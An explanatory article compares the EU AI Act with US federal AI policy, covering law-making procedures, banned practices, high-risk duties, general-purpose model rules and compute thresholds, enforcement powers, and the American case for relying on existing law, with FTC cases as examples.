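# The EU AI Act and US federal AI policy: two regulatory philosophies, their effects on developers and workers, and the positions of the left

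## What is being compared

The European Union (EU) and the United States regulate artificial intelligence (AI) differently. The EU has one binding AI law for its 27 member states, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act. It sorts AI models and uses of AI by risk and sets duties before harm occurs. The US has no federal equivalent. The federal government relies on older laws about medicine, employment, credit and other fields, on voluntary standards and on presidential orders. Since June 2026, it has also controlled the release of some AI models without a new statute.

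A European regulation and an American executive order are very different legal instruments. A regulation takes years to make and is hard to undo, while a president can sign an executive order in an afternoon and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. The usual summary, that Europe regulates AI and America does not, is misleading mostly because it treats such different instruments as the same.

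### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all EU legislation. Its draft goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers. Both may amend the draft, and both must adopt the same text for it to become law. The procedure allows for three readings, but more than 85% of laws pass by the beginning of the second, according to the Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. Much of the bargaining happens in "trilogues", informal meetings between negotiators from the three institutions, and any deal they reach still needs a formal vote.

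The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to Smuha and Yeung's *The European Union's AI Act*, the Council's position of December 2022 narrowed the definition of AI and added exceptions, including for national security. But the Parliament's position of June 2023 widened the definition again and added remedies for people affected by AI systems. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, so the negotiators also added rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which the Commission's draft had not covered. The EU published the final text on 12 July 2024.

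The AI Act is a regulation in the EU's legal sense, so a company in Dublin and a company in Warsaw work under the same text. A regulation binds throughout the EU as it stands, whereas a directive sets a goal that each member state must write into its own law, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *How does EU legislation come about*.

News reports often confuse the date such a law enters into force with the date it starts to apply. *The EU law-making process* (Northern Ireland Assembly, 2024) notes that a law enters into force shortly after publication but has legal effect only from its date of application, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the first bans applied in February 2025, the rules on general-purpose models in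 August 2025 and most of the rest on 2 August 2026. The last of the rules for "high-risk" systems will apply only in August 2028, so a duty under the Act may not bind any company yet, even though the Act is in force.

Changing a regulation means going through the whole procedure again, beginning with a new Commission proposal. The 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, officially the "Digital Omnibus on AI", took about eight months, which is fast for the EU. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* traces it from the proposal of 19 November 2025 to entry into force on 27 July 2026. The Parliament voted on 16 June, 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The ministers voted on 29 June, according to the Council of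 the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

### How the US federal government makes a rule

A federal statute needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Congress has rarely passed one on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025) found that no federal law gave any agency broad authority over the development or use of AI. Most of the AI laws Congress had passed were narrower.

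Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, but not enough seats to override a veto on their own. They won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). An override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes. President Trump has promised both to use the veto and to work with Democrats (Landers 2026, *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress*). For the rest of this presidency, an AI statute therefore needs either Trump's consent or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

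Agency rules rank below statutes. Congress gives an agency power over some field, as it gave the Food and Drug Administration power over medicines, and the agency writes the detailed requirements. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and explains its final choice, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency skipped a step or went beyond what Congress allowed.

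An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal officials. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress. A later president can generally revoke it. An agency that acts on an order must still follow the statutes that govern the agency. If it doesn't, courts can set its action aside, even though they cannot review the president directly under the Administrative Procedure Act.

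A president can order agencies to use powers they already have, change their priorities, write reports, or buy one kind of software rather than another. But without a statute behind the order, the president cannot require developers to hold a licence, fine a company for failing to test its model, give an agency a power that Congress never gave it, or cancel a state's law. The leading case is from 1952, when the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's test from that case, under which the president's authority is strongest with Congress's backing, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest against Congress's will.

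AI policy offers a recent example of the limit, though the president evidently still influenced state legislation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip out of a budget bill a clause that would have stopped the states from regulating AI. Lawyers call displacing state law in this way preemption, and Trump could not do it by executive order. Instead, on 11 December 2025, he directed federal officials to challenge state AI laws and to consider withholding federal money. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, credits that order with getting Colorado, Utah and other states to cut back their legislation. The order was probably not the only cause, since industry had also been pressing Colorado, according to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

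### Before or after harm, one law or many

Two contrasts run through this comparison, and one is about timing. Ex ante rules set conditions that a product must meet before anyone sells or uses it, while ex post rules attach consequences once harm has happened. Every rich country regulates drugs both ways, requiring companies to win approval before they sell a pill (ex ante) and letting patients sue over side effects (ex post).

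Cars show that "ex ante" covers more than one arrangement. Both the EU and the US have written safety standards that apply before sale. In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the maker can market it. In the US, makers certify their own vehicles and need nobody's approval, as ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* explains, but the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has run a programme of compliance tests since 1968.

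The AI Act's duties apply before sale, as in European car approval. But the GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that in many cases the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, may itself declare that the system complies. In that respect the AI Act looks more like US car regulation.

The other contrast is between sectoral regulation and a single cross-sector law, which European lawyers call "horizontal". Under sectoral regulation, a medical regulator oversees AI that looks for tumours in scans, an employment regulator oversees AI that ranks job applicants, and a financial regulator oversees AI that scores people for loans, each under laws that mostly predate the technology. Under a cross-sector law, one statute covers all three because they are all AI. A product can fall under both kinds of law, as a car does under vehicle-safety standards and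 the general law on defective products.

The European Commission chose the horizontal approach because, according to its *AI Act* page, existing law protects people only in part. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a rejected job applicant may have trouble showing unfair treatment. An opponent might reply that an employment regulator could require explanations too, without a new law for every other industry. Much of the dispute between the two philosophies is about whether the problems AI causes in hiring, medicine and lending are similar enough to regulate together.

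The two contrasts are independent. Drug approval, for example, is sectoral and ex ante, while the law on defective products is cross-sector and largely ex post. The AI Act is cross-sector and ex ante. The US federal approach is sectoral, and whether it is also ex post depends on the sector. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI medical devices before sale, so it is wrong to say that US regulators act only after harm occurs in the case of the tumour software, but much closer to the truth for a chatbot.

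### Rights-driven and market-driven regulation

The best-known labels for the two philosophies come from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, an essay drawn from her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, divides the regulation of the digital economy into three models. The American model is market-driven. It protects free speech and the incentive to innovate, and it gives government a small role, on the view that intervention harms both efficiency and liberty. The European model is rights-driven and requires government to protect fundamental rights such as privacy and dignity, preserve democratic institutions and see that the gains are shared fairly. The Chinese model is state-driven. Bradford writes that Americans tend to worry that governments do not understand technology, while Europeans tend to worry that technology companies do not understand constitutional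 democracy.

This account still describes the reasons people give well, but it no longer fits what the US government does. It treats US policy as settled, when the policy changes with the president. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order whose principles included safety, civil rights and workers' rights. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and that July his administration published an AI Action Plan. CERRE reads the plan as a second turn, away from the free market and towards federal influence over everything from energy supply and chips to models and technical standards, in the name of a race with China. Its study calls Bradford's book already "dated" and places current US policy closer to the Chinese model. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the study support or input. The comparison with China is debatable, since the plan is a statement of intent and a government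 can promote an industry without commanding it. But "market-driven" clearly leaves out a lot of what the plan proposes.

Comparing the AI Act with US federal policy also leaves out the states, which have written most of the country's binding rules specifically for AI. State legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by the GW Regulatory Studies Center's count. Huq's *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (2025) compares Colorado's 2024 AI law to the AI Act because both set duties in advance for risky uses. Colorado's legislature removed the risk-management duties in May 2026, but two months later Illinois required AI labs to have independent auditors examine their safety practices.

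A smaller problem on the European side is that "rights-driven" may describe the AI Act's purpose better than how it works. Smuha and Yeung object that the Commission's proposal gave no rights to the people whom AI systems affect. It only placed obligations on companies, as EU safety law does for toys and medical devices.

The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* reports that Wenlong Li considers these labels valuable but thinks they miss how much goes on inside each system and how quickly each one changes. That assessment seems about right. Huq also doubts Bradford's forecast that the European model would become the main alternative to China's. Huq expects countries to agree on some rules, but in a limited area and without Europe leading them.

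### The main dates

The Commission's proposal to loosen the AI Act and Trump's order against state AI laws came about three weeks apart.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | Smuha and Yeung |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs an executive order on safe AI | CERRE |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act | European Parliament Research |
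| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs an order to remove barriers to AI | GW Regulatory Studies Center |
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws | GW Regulatory Studies Center |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to amend the AI Act | Digital Policy Alert |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | GW Regulatory Studies Center |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts the 2026 amendment | Council of the EU |
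| 6 July 2026 | Illinois requires independent safety audits of AI labs | GW Regulatory Studies Center |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act's remaining rules apply | European Parliament Research |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | Mesa |

### Who counts as the left

Party labels in Europe and the US don't match closely. In most of Europe, social democrats, Greens and socialists run as separate parties, and they sit in separate groups in the European Parliament. In the US, the Democratic Party contains nearly the same range of opinion. Mesa reports that at least five candidates backed by the Democratic Socialists of America, a membership organisation and not a party, won seats in November 2026, alongside moderates such as James Talarico of Texas and Roy Cooper of North Carolina. Attributing a single position to the Democrats is therefore riskier than attributing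 one to the Greens.

"The left" here covers four kinds of people and organisations. They often disagree, so it matters which one holds a given position. The centre-left parties are the social democrats and Greens in Europe and the mainstream of the Democratic Party in the US. They vote on laws and argue mostly about the terms on which companies may build and sell AI. Trade unions care first about who decides to bring in a system that assigns shifts or ranks staff, and whether the staff have a say. They lobby for laws but can also bargain directly with employers, so they may want different things from a law than a party does.

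Socialist parties, whose nearest US counterpart is the Democratic Socialists of America, also ask who owns the technology and the data centres it runs on. The radical critics are writers and campaigners, most of whom hold no elected office and have no members to answer to. They doubt that European-style or American-style rules can make the present AI industry acceptable, and some oppose laws that the centre-left parties count as victories.

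People outside the left also want rules for AI. Ninety-nine senators, most of them Republicans, voted to let states keep regulating it.

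## The European case: set duties before harm occurs

A bank turns down a loan application because a scoring system rated the applicant a poor risk. The system may have learned to give lower scores to people from certain postcodes where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. That may be unlawful discrimination, but the applicant is unlikely to find out, because they see only their own refusal and not the thousands of other decisions that would show a pattern. The bank may never have looked for one either. Defenders of the AI Act use cases like this to argue that relying on victims to sue does little for people who cannot tell that they are victims.

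Harm to rights is also hard to undo, and legislators wrote this assumption into Article 7 of the AI Act. The text in force since July 2026, marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the European Commission to consider how easily people could reverse a bad outcome before it adds a use of AI to the high-risk list. The Commission may not count harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

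The Dutch childcare benefits affair is a much-cited example. During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, with help from a risk-scoring system that used nationality as a factor, and many families fell deep into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the data protection regulator later fined the tax authority. Opponents of new AI rules can take the fine as proof that existing law covered the problem, though defenders can answer that it came years too late to help the families.

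The single-market argument is less stirring, but it did more to shape the law. If each of the 27 member states wrote its own AI rules, a start-up in Lisbon would need 27 sets of legal advice to sell across the EU. The Act rests mainly on the treaty article that lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of trade. Smuha and Yeung therefore rank common rules and free trade ahead of protecting people among the Act's aims. The drawback of common rules is that a member state that finds a gap in the Act generally cannot fill it with its own law.

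Defenders also argue that rules help AI to spread. A hospital that cannot tell a careful vendor from a careless one may buy from neither, but a legal minimum standard gives it some reason to buy. The Commission states on its *AI Act* page that the rules aim for trustworthy AI. The argument that rules increase adoption is the least tested part of the case, since people also adopt many products they do not much trust.

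The EU tried a voluntary approach before it legislated. In 2018 the Commission resisted calls for new legislation and convened 52 experts, about half of them from industry, to write ethics guidelines that companies could choose to follow. The group published the guidelines in April 2019 and recommended new legal safeguards two months later. Two of the Act's sharpest critics took part in the process that led to it: Karen Yeung was a member of the group, and Nathalie Smuha coordinated it.

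### What the Act bans

The Act adds no new duties for most AI. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses, and requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots. General-purpose models have separate rules.

Article 5 contains the bans, and the Commission counts nine of them:

- harmful manipulation
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime
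- scraping facial images from the internet or security cameras to build databases
- reading emotions at work or in schools
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children

Most of these bans are narrower than their short names suggest. Manipulation is illegal only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Crime prediction is illegal only if it rests solely on profiling or personality traits, so police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts. A company may not use AI to read its employees' emotions to judge their enthusiasm, but it may use it for medical or safety reasons, such as detecting a tired driver.

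The ban on live identification by police caused the biggest fight. The Parliament wanted no exceptions, but Smuha and Yeung report that the negotiators restored them. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and victims of abduction, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. Critics object that a city must install the cameras before it can use any exception, and will then be tempted to use them for other purposes.

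The 2026 amendment added the ban on sexual images, which takes effect in December 2026. The ban covers apps built to make such images, as well as any general image generator whose developer has not put reasonable safeguards in place, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without much technical work.

### How a use becomes high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product such as a lift, toy or medical device, and EU law already requires an outside body to check that product. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component by excluding features that only add convenience or improve performance, unless their failure would endanger someone.

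Other systems become high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III of the Act lists specific uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The same statistical technique is therefore high-risk when used to score borrowers but unregulated when used to recommend films. The Commission can add uses within the eight high-risk areas on its own, but adding a ninth area would require a new law.

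Under Article 6, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk because it does only a minor job. The law names four kinds of minor job: doing a narrow procedural task, polishing work that a person has already finished, spotting departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, and preparing material for a later assessment. Software that files the documents in a loan application would probably qualify, but software that scores the applicant's credit would not, because it profiles the person's finances and the exception never covers systems that profile people.

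The provider decides whether the exception applies, but it must write down its reasons before sale, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. This worries Smuha and Yeung, because the list was meant to make the law's scope certain, and a company judging its own system has an obvious interest in claiming the exception. Regulators can at least use the database to see which companies have claimed it.

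### What the provider must do

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main duties for high-risk systems. The table follows the version in Osborne Clarke's text and gives examples of what each duty might mean for a firm that sells credit-scoring software to banks.

| Article | The provider must | Example for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, reduce them, and repeat this for as long as the system is in use | Ask whether the score shuts out a protected group, or what happens if a landlord uses it on tenants |
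| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check the data for bias | Include enough young borrowers and recent immigrants |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before sale and keep it current | Describe the data, the design and the test results |
| 12 | Build in automatic logs | Let an investigator retrace one refusal |
| 13 | Tell the customer how accurate the system is and where it fails | Warn that scores for self-employed people are less reliable |
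| 14 | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Let a loan officer set the score aside |
| 15 | Make the system suitably accurate, robust and secure | Protect it against people who tamper with the training data |

The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and any logs under its control for at least six months. If a rejected borrower goes to court, these records may be the only way to establish what happened. Duties that apply before harm occurs can therefore make later remedies more useful.

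A firm needs to know people's ethnicity to check whether its system treats ethnic groups differently, but European privacy law restricts the use of that information. Article 4a of the AI Act lets providers use it to find and correct bias if no other data will do, and requires them to delete it afterwards.

The table contains no numbers because the law sets no numerical limits, such as a minimum accuracy for a credit score or a maximum gap in error rates between men and women. The law requires accuracy to be "appropriate" and the remaining risk to be "acceptable", so somebody has to decide what these words mean.

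### Who checks

Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets Articles 9 to 15. In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider runs this assessment itself. For biometrics, the eighth area, it may need a "notified body", a private organisation that a member state has approved to inspect and certify products. A biometrics provider may still assess its own system if it has fully applied official technical standards. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the procedure that already exists for the product.

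The provider then signs a declaration that the system complies, adds the CE mark also used on toys and phone chargers, and registers the system. If it later changes the system substantially, it must repeat the assessment. National authorities can demand documents, investigate and take a system off the market, but they mostly act after the sale and when they have reason for suspicion. As Smuha and Yeung point out, this is far more permissive than European drug regulation.

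Technical standards are supposed to define the Act's vague terms. Since 1985, EU product laws have tended to set only the essential requirements and leave the details to European standards bodies, which are private organisations. In May 2023, the Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission publishes the reference of a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

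The standards are voluntary. A company may decide for itself what "acceptable" risk means, but it must then defend its interpretation and may be fined if it is wrong. Most companies will probably follow the standards, so the committees that write them will decide much of what the law requires in practice.

### What users of AI must do, and what the public must hear

The bank in the example is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and check that any data it feeds in are relevant. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell borrowers that a high-risk system is helping to decide their applications. Employers have a similar duty to tell workers when a high-risk system is used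 on them.

Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment covers who the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, will supply a questionnaire and an automated tool for this. Smuha and Yeung fear that the assessment will become a box-ticking exercise.

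A deployer can also become a provider by accident. If the bank licenses an ordinary chatbot and instructs it to rate loan applications, the bank has given the system a high-risk purpose and, under Article 25, must meet all of a provider's duties.

Article 50 adds disclosure duties that apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Companies that provide chatbots must ensure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must label it, although an obviously artistic or satirical work needs only a discreet notice. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

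### Rules for general-purpose models

A list of uses works badly for general-purpose models, because the developer of a large language model does not know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to screen asylum claims. The Act therefore regulates these models directly, while the rules above cover how they are used.

A provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

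Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that could arise from the most capable models and spread through the many products built on them. A provider of such a model must test it, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model against theft and attack.

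Regulators need some way to pick out these models. The Act presumes that a model belongs among them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens gives

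6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is 3.6 times the threshold. With the same training data, a model would cross the line at about 111 billion parameters.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the estimate should include only that fraction. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, its total would be 3.6 × 10^24, well below the threshold. However, the Act counts all the computation used in training, including any later rounds that the rule of thumb leaves out.

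Smuha and Yeung call the threshold rather arbitrary, because models below it can also be dangerous. They cite the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who observed that the industry was moving towards smaller but more powerful models. This criticism is fair of a fixed number, but less so of the Act as a whole, which uses the number only as a presumption. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and it must update the threshold as technology changes. The threshold's advantage is speed, because a company can usually estimate its training compute before training begins, long before anyone can test what the model does. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

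### The Code of Practice

The Act does not define adequate testing of a model. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter commits companies, among other things, not to get around paywalls when collecting training data.

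The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies agree to examine four dangers in particular: loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept and send the AI Office a report on each model. They also agree to let outside evaluators test their models, with some exceptions. Here the Code goes further than the Act, which lets providers do all the testing themselves.

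By August 2025, the companies that had signed the whole Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's list of signatories at that time included no major Chinese developer.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code are not exempt from the law. Signatories may cite the Code as evidence that they comply, until official standards replace it. Meta has the same legal duties as Google but must show by other means that it meets them, as must xAI on transparency and copyright. A company that doesn't sign has more freedom over how it complies, but also a greater risk that the AI Office will disagree that it has complied.

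### What the AI Office can do

The duties on models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce these duties, so model developers do not have to deal with 27 national regulators.

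The European Commission can demand documents and other information to judge whether the provider of an AI model complies. If these do not settle the question, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can then tell the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office.

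Fines back up each of these steps. A provider that breaks the rules on models, intentionally or through negligence, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a provider can be fined for refusing a request for information, even if its model breaks no rule.

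The same company, with €20 billion in annual turnover, could also be fined up to 7% of it, or €1.4 billion, for a banned practice, and up to €600 million for breaking the duties on high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office wider powers over AI systems that companies build on their own models, including on-site inspections. If such a company defies a binding order, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with the same turnover.

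Stan also reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this looks doubtful. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and the Act contains no procedure for approving a model. The provider must have done its own safety work by the time of release, but it does not need to wait for the Commission's approval.

### Do product-safety methods fit fundamental rights?

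The AI Act takes its regulatory methods from the laws that keep dangerous toys and faulty lifts off the market. Smuha and Yeung argue that these methods are poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights, which is probably the most serious legal objection to the Act from people who share its aims.

Smuha and Yeung argue that nobody can measure discrimination or a violation of privacy the way an engineer can measure the lead in a toy, where a committee can agree on a safe limit. Courts decide case by case whether an interference with a right is lawful, based on the right, the context and whether the interference is necessary in a democratic society. Under the standards bodies' rules, however, requirements must be objectively verifiable. Smuha and Yeung doubt that anyone can write such a standard for a fundamental right, or say what an "acceptable" remaining risk to one would be.

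Smuha and Yeung also object to who makes the decisions. The provider judges whether the risk is acceptable, although other people bear it. Large companies have the money and staff to dominate standards committees, whose members are mostly engineers with little training in human rights law. Campaign groups can join, but few can afford to. Neither the Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. They also complain that the public must pay to read the standards. That objection is now weak, because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that people must have free access to standards that form part of EU law.

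Smuha and Yeung cite a study of self-assessment by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan, who compared toy recalls in the EU, where makers certify their own toys, with recalls in the US, which requires independent testing. Over two years the EU had 9 to 20 times as many recalls. This suggests that more unsafe toys reach shops under self-assessment, but does not prove it, because EU inspectors may be better at finding them. The comparison does show that the US is sometimes stricter than the EU before a product is sold.

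Independent checks can also fail. A respected German notified body certified the breast implants of the French company PIP, which had filled them with industrial silicone. About 40,000 women in France received them. The certifier had audited the company's quality management system, as the rules allowed, and had no duty to inspect the implants. Smuha and Yeung argue that the case shows the danger of checking paperwork instead of products. It also makes their criticism harder to act on, because sending every credit-scoring system to a notified body would not be enough.

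Defenders of the Act have a good reply to part of this, because authorities can still act after a system receives the CE mark. Osborne Clarke's text shows that under Article 82 an authority can order changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still threatens people's rights. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation. If the standards neglect fundamental rights, the Commission may write its own specifications, as long as no suitable standard is published or expected soon. It can also require outside assessment for more of the uses in Annex III.

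People affected by AI have also gained modest rights since the Commission's first proposal. Anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, and the authority must take the complaint into account but need not rule on it. A borrower whom a bank rejects on the basis of a high-risk system can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation does not overturn the refusal, but the borrower described at the start of this section would at least know that a system had been involved.

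A more basic reply is that the Act does not need to measure rights. A provider can compare how often its system rejects creditworthy women with how often it rejects creditworthy men. Courts still decide whether the difference amounts to unlawful discrimination under existing equality law, which the Act leaves in place. On this view, the Act's purpose is to ensure that someone has run the test and kept the result.

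This reply works, but it concedes that the Act provides evidence rather than a guarantee that a system with a CE mark respects people's rights, even though a buyer might reasonably take the mark as that guarantee. It also makes the Act depend on other laws, and on regulators and courts with the time to use them. Smuha and Yeung also expect data protection law and human rights law to do more than the AI Act to protect people. But they agree that AI needs binding duties and do not want the EU to return to voluntary guidelines.

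Before the 2026 amendment, no evidence of how well the Act works was expected until the end of 2026. Evidence on high-risk systems will take longer. The amendment postponed the duties for these systems by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for AI in products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide. Providers of credit-scoring systems, which fall under Annex III, therefore have until December 2027 to comply.

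## The American case: use existing law and let developers move first

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1970s law, an American bank that rejects a loan application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The act's rules don't allow the bank to say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, confirmed that this duty applies however complex the bank's algorithm is. Rejected applicants in the US therefore already have, under a law that never mentions AI, some of what the AI Act will give applicants in the EU from December 2027.

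Americans who want few new AI laws argue largely from examples of existing law that already covers AI. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a chatbot commits it, and a manufacturer owes damages for a defective product whether or not the product contains software. Supporters of this approach want legislators to wait until someone finds a real gap in these laws before filling it.

### The argument for waiting

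Democrats once shared this preference. In 1997 the Clinton White House published a framework for electronic commerce under which the private sector would lead and government would avoid undue restrictions. Supporters credit that choice with the success of American internet companies, though a large home market and plentiful venture capital surely helped too.

The Trump administration set out its version of this case in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which argues that AI is too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage. The plan told federal agencies to find and then revise or repeal rules that hold AI back. It also told them to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding, but promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

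The argument for the plan is that nobody can list the uses of a general technology in advance, so a law written early will probably regulate the wrong things. The AI Act's history supports this, since its first draft did not anticipate general-purpose models. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) would allow new governance only where clear market failures affect AI adoption and research, or where a lack of regulatory certainty prevents important development. A credit-scoring system that sells well but treats one group of borrowers unfairly might not meet this narrow test.

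The European argument that people may not know they have been harmed can also be used against regulation. If a start-up abandons a tool for detecting tumours because compliance costs too much, the patients it would have helped never hear of it, and no one complains on their behalf. Officials therefore hear far more about the harm products cause than about the harm that results when useful products are never released.

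Compliance costs also affect competition. Suppose documenting and testing a system costs $2 million a year, whatever the company's size. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 40% for one with $5 million. The large company may even welcome the rule because it burdens smaller competitors. This is an argument against duties that apply to every provider of a high-risk system, but a much weaker one against the American laws on frontier models, whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue.

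The Action Plan also treats AI as a race with China that the US must win for economic and military reasons. The argument is that if American developers slow down, other countries will build on Chinese models and the US will have less say over how anyone uses AI. This is a reason to avoid rules that would slow American companies substantially, but it doesn't establish which rules would do that. It can also justify more government control, as it did when the administration applied export controls to American models in June 2026.

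### How existing law reaches AI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1914 law against unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In December 2023 the FTC used this test against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters. Staff followed some of them around the shop or accused them in front of their families. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years.

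The FTC brought that case without an AI law, which supports the argument for light-touch regulation. But Rite Aid used the system from 2012 to 2020, so the order came long after the harm. The order also included no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice.

Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, and barred it from offering that service. In December 2025, under new leadership but the same statute, the FTC cancelled the order, citing the AI Action Plan.

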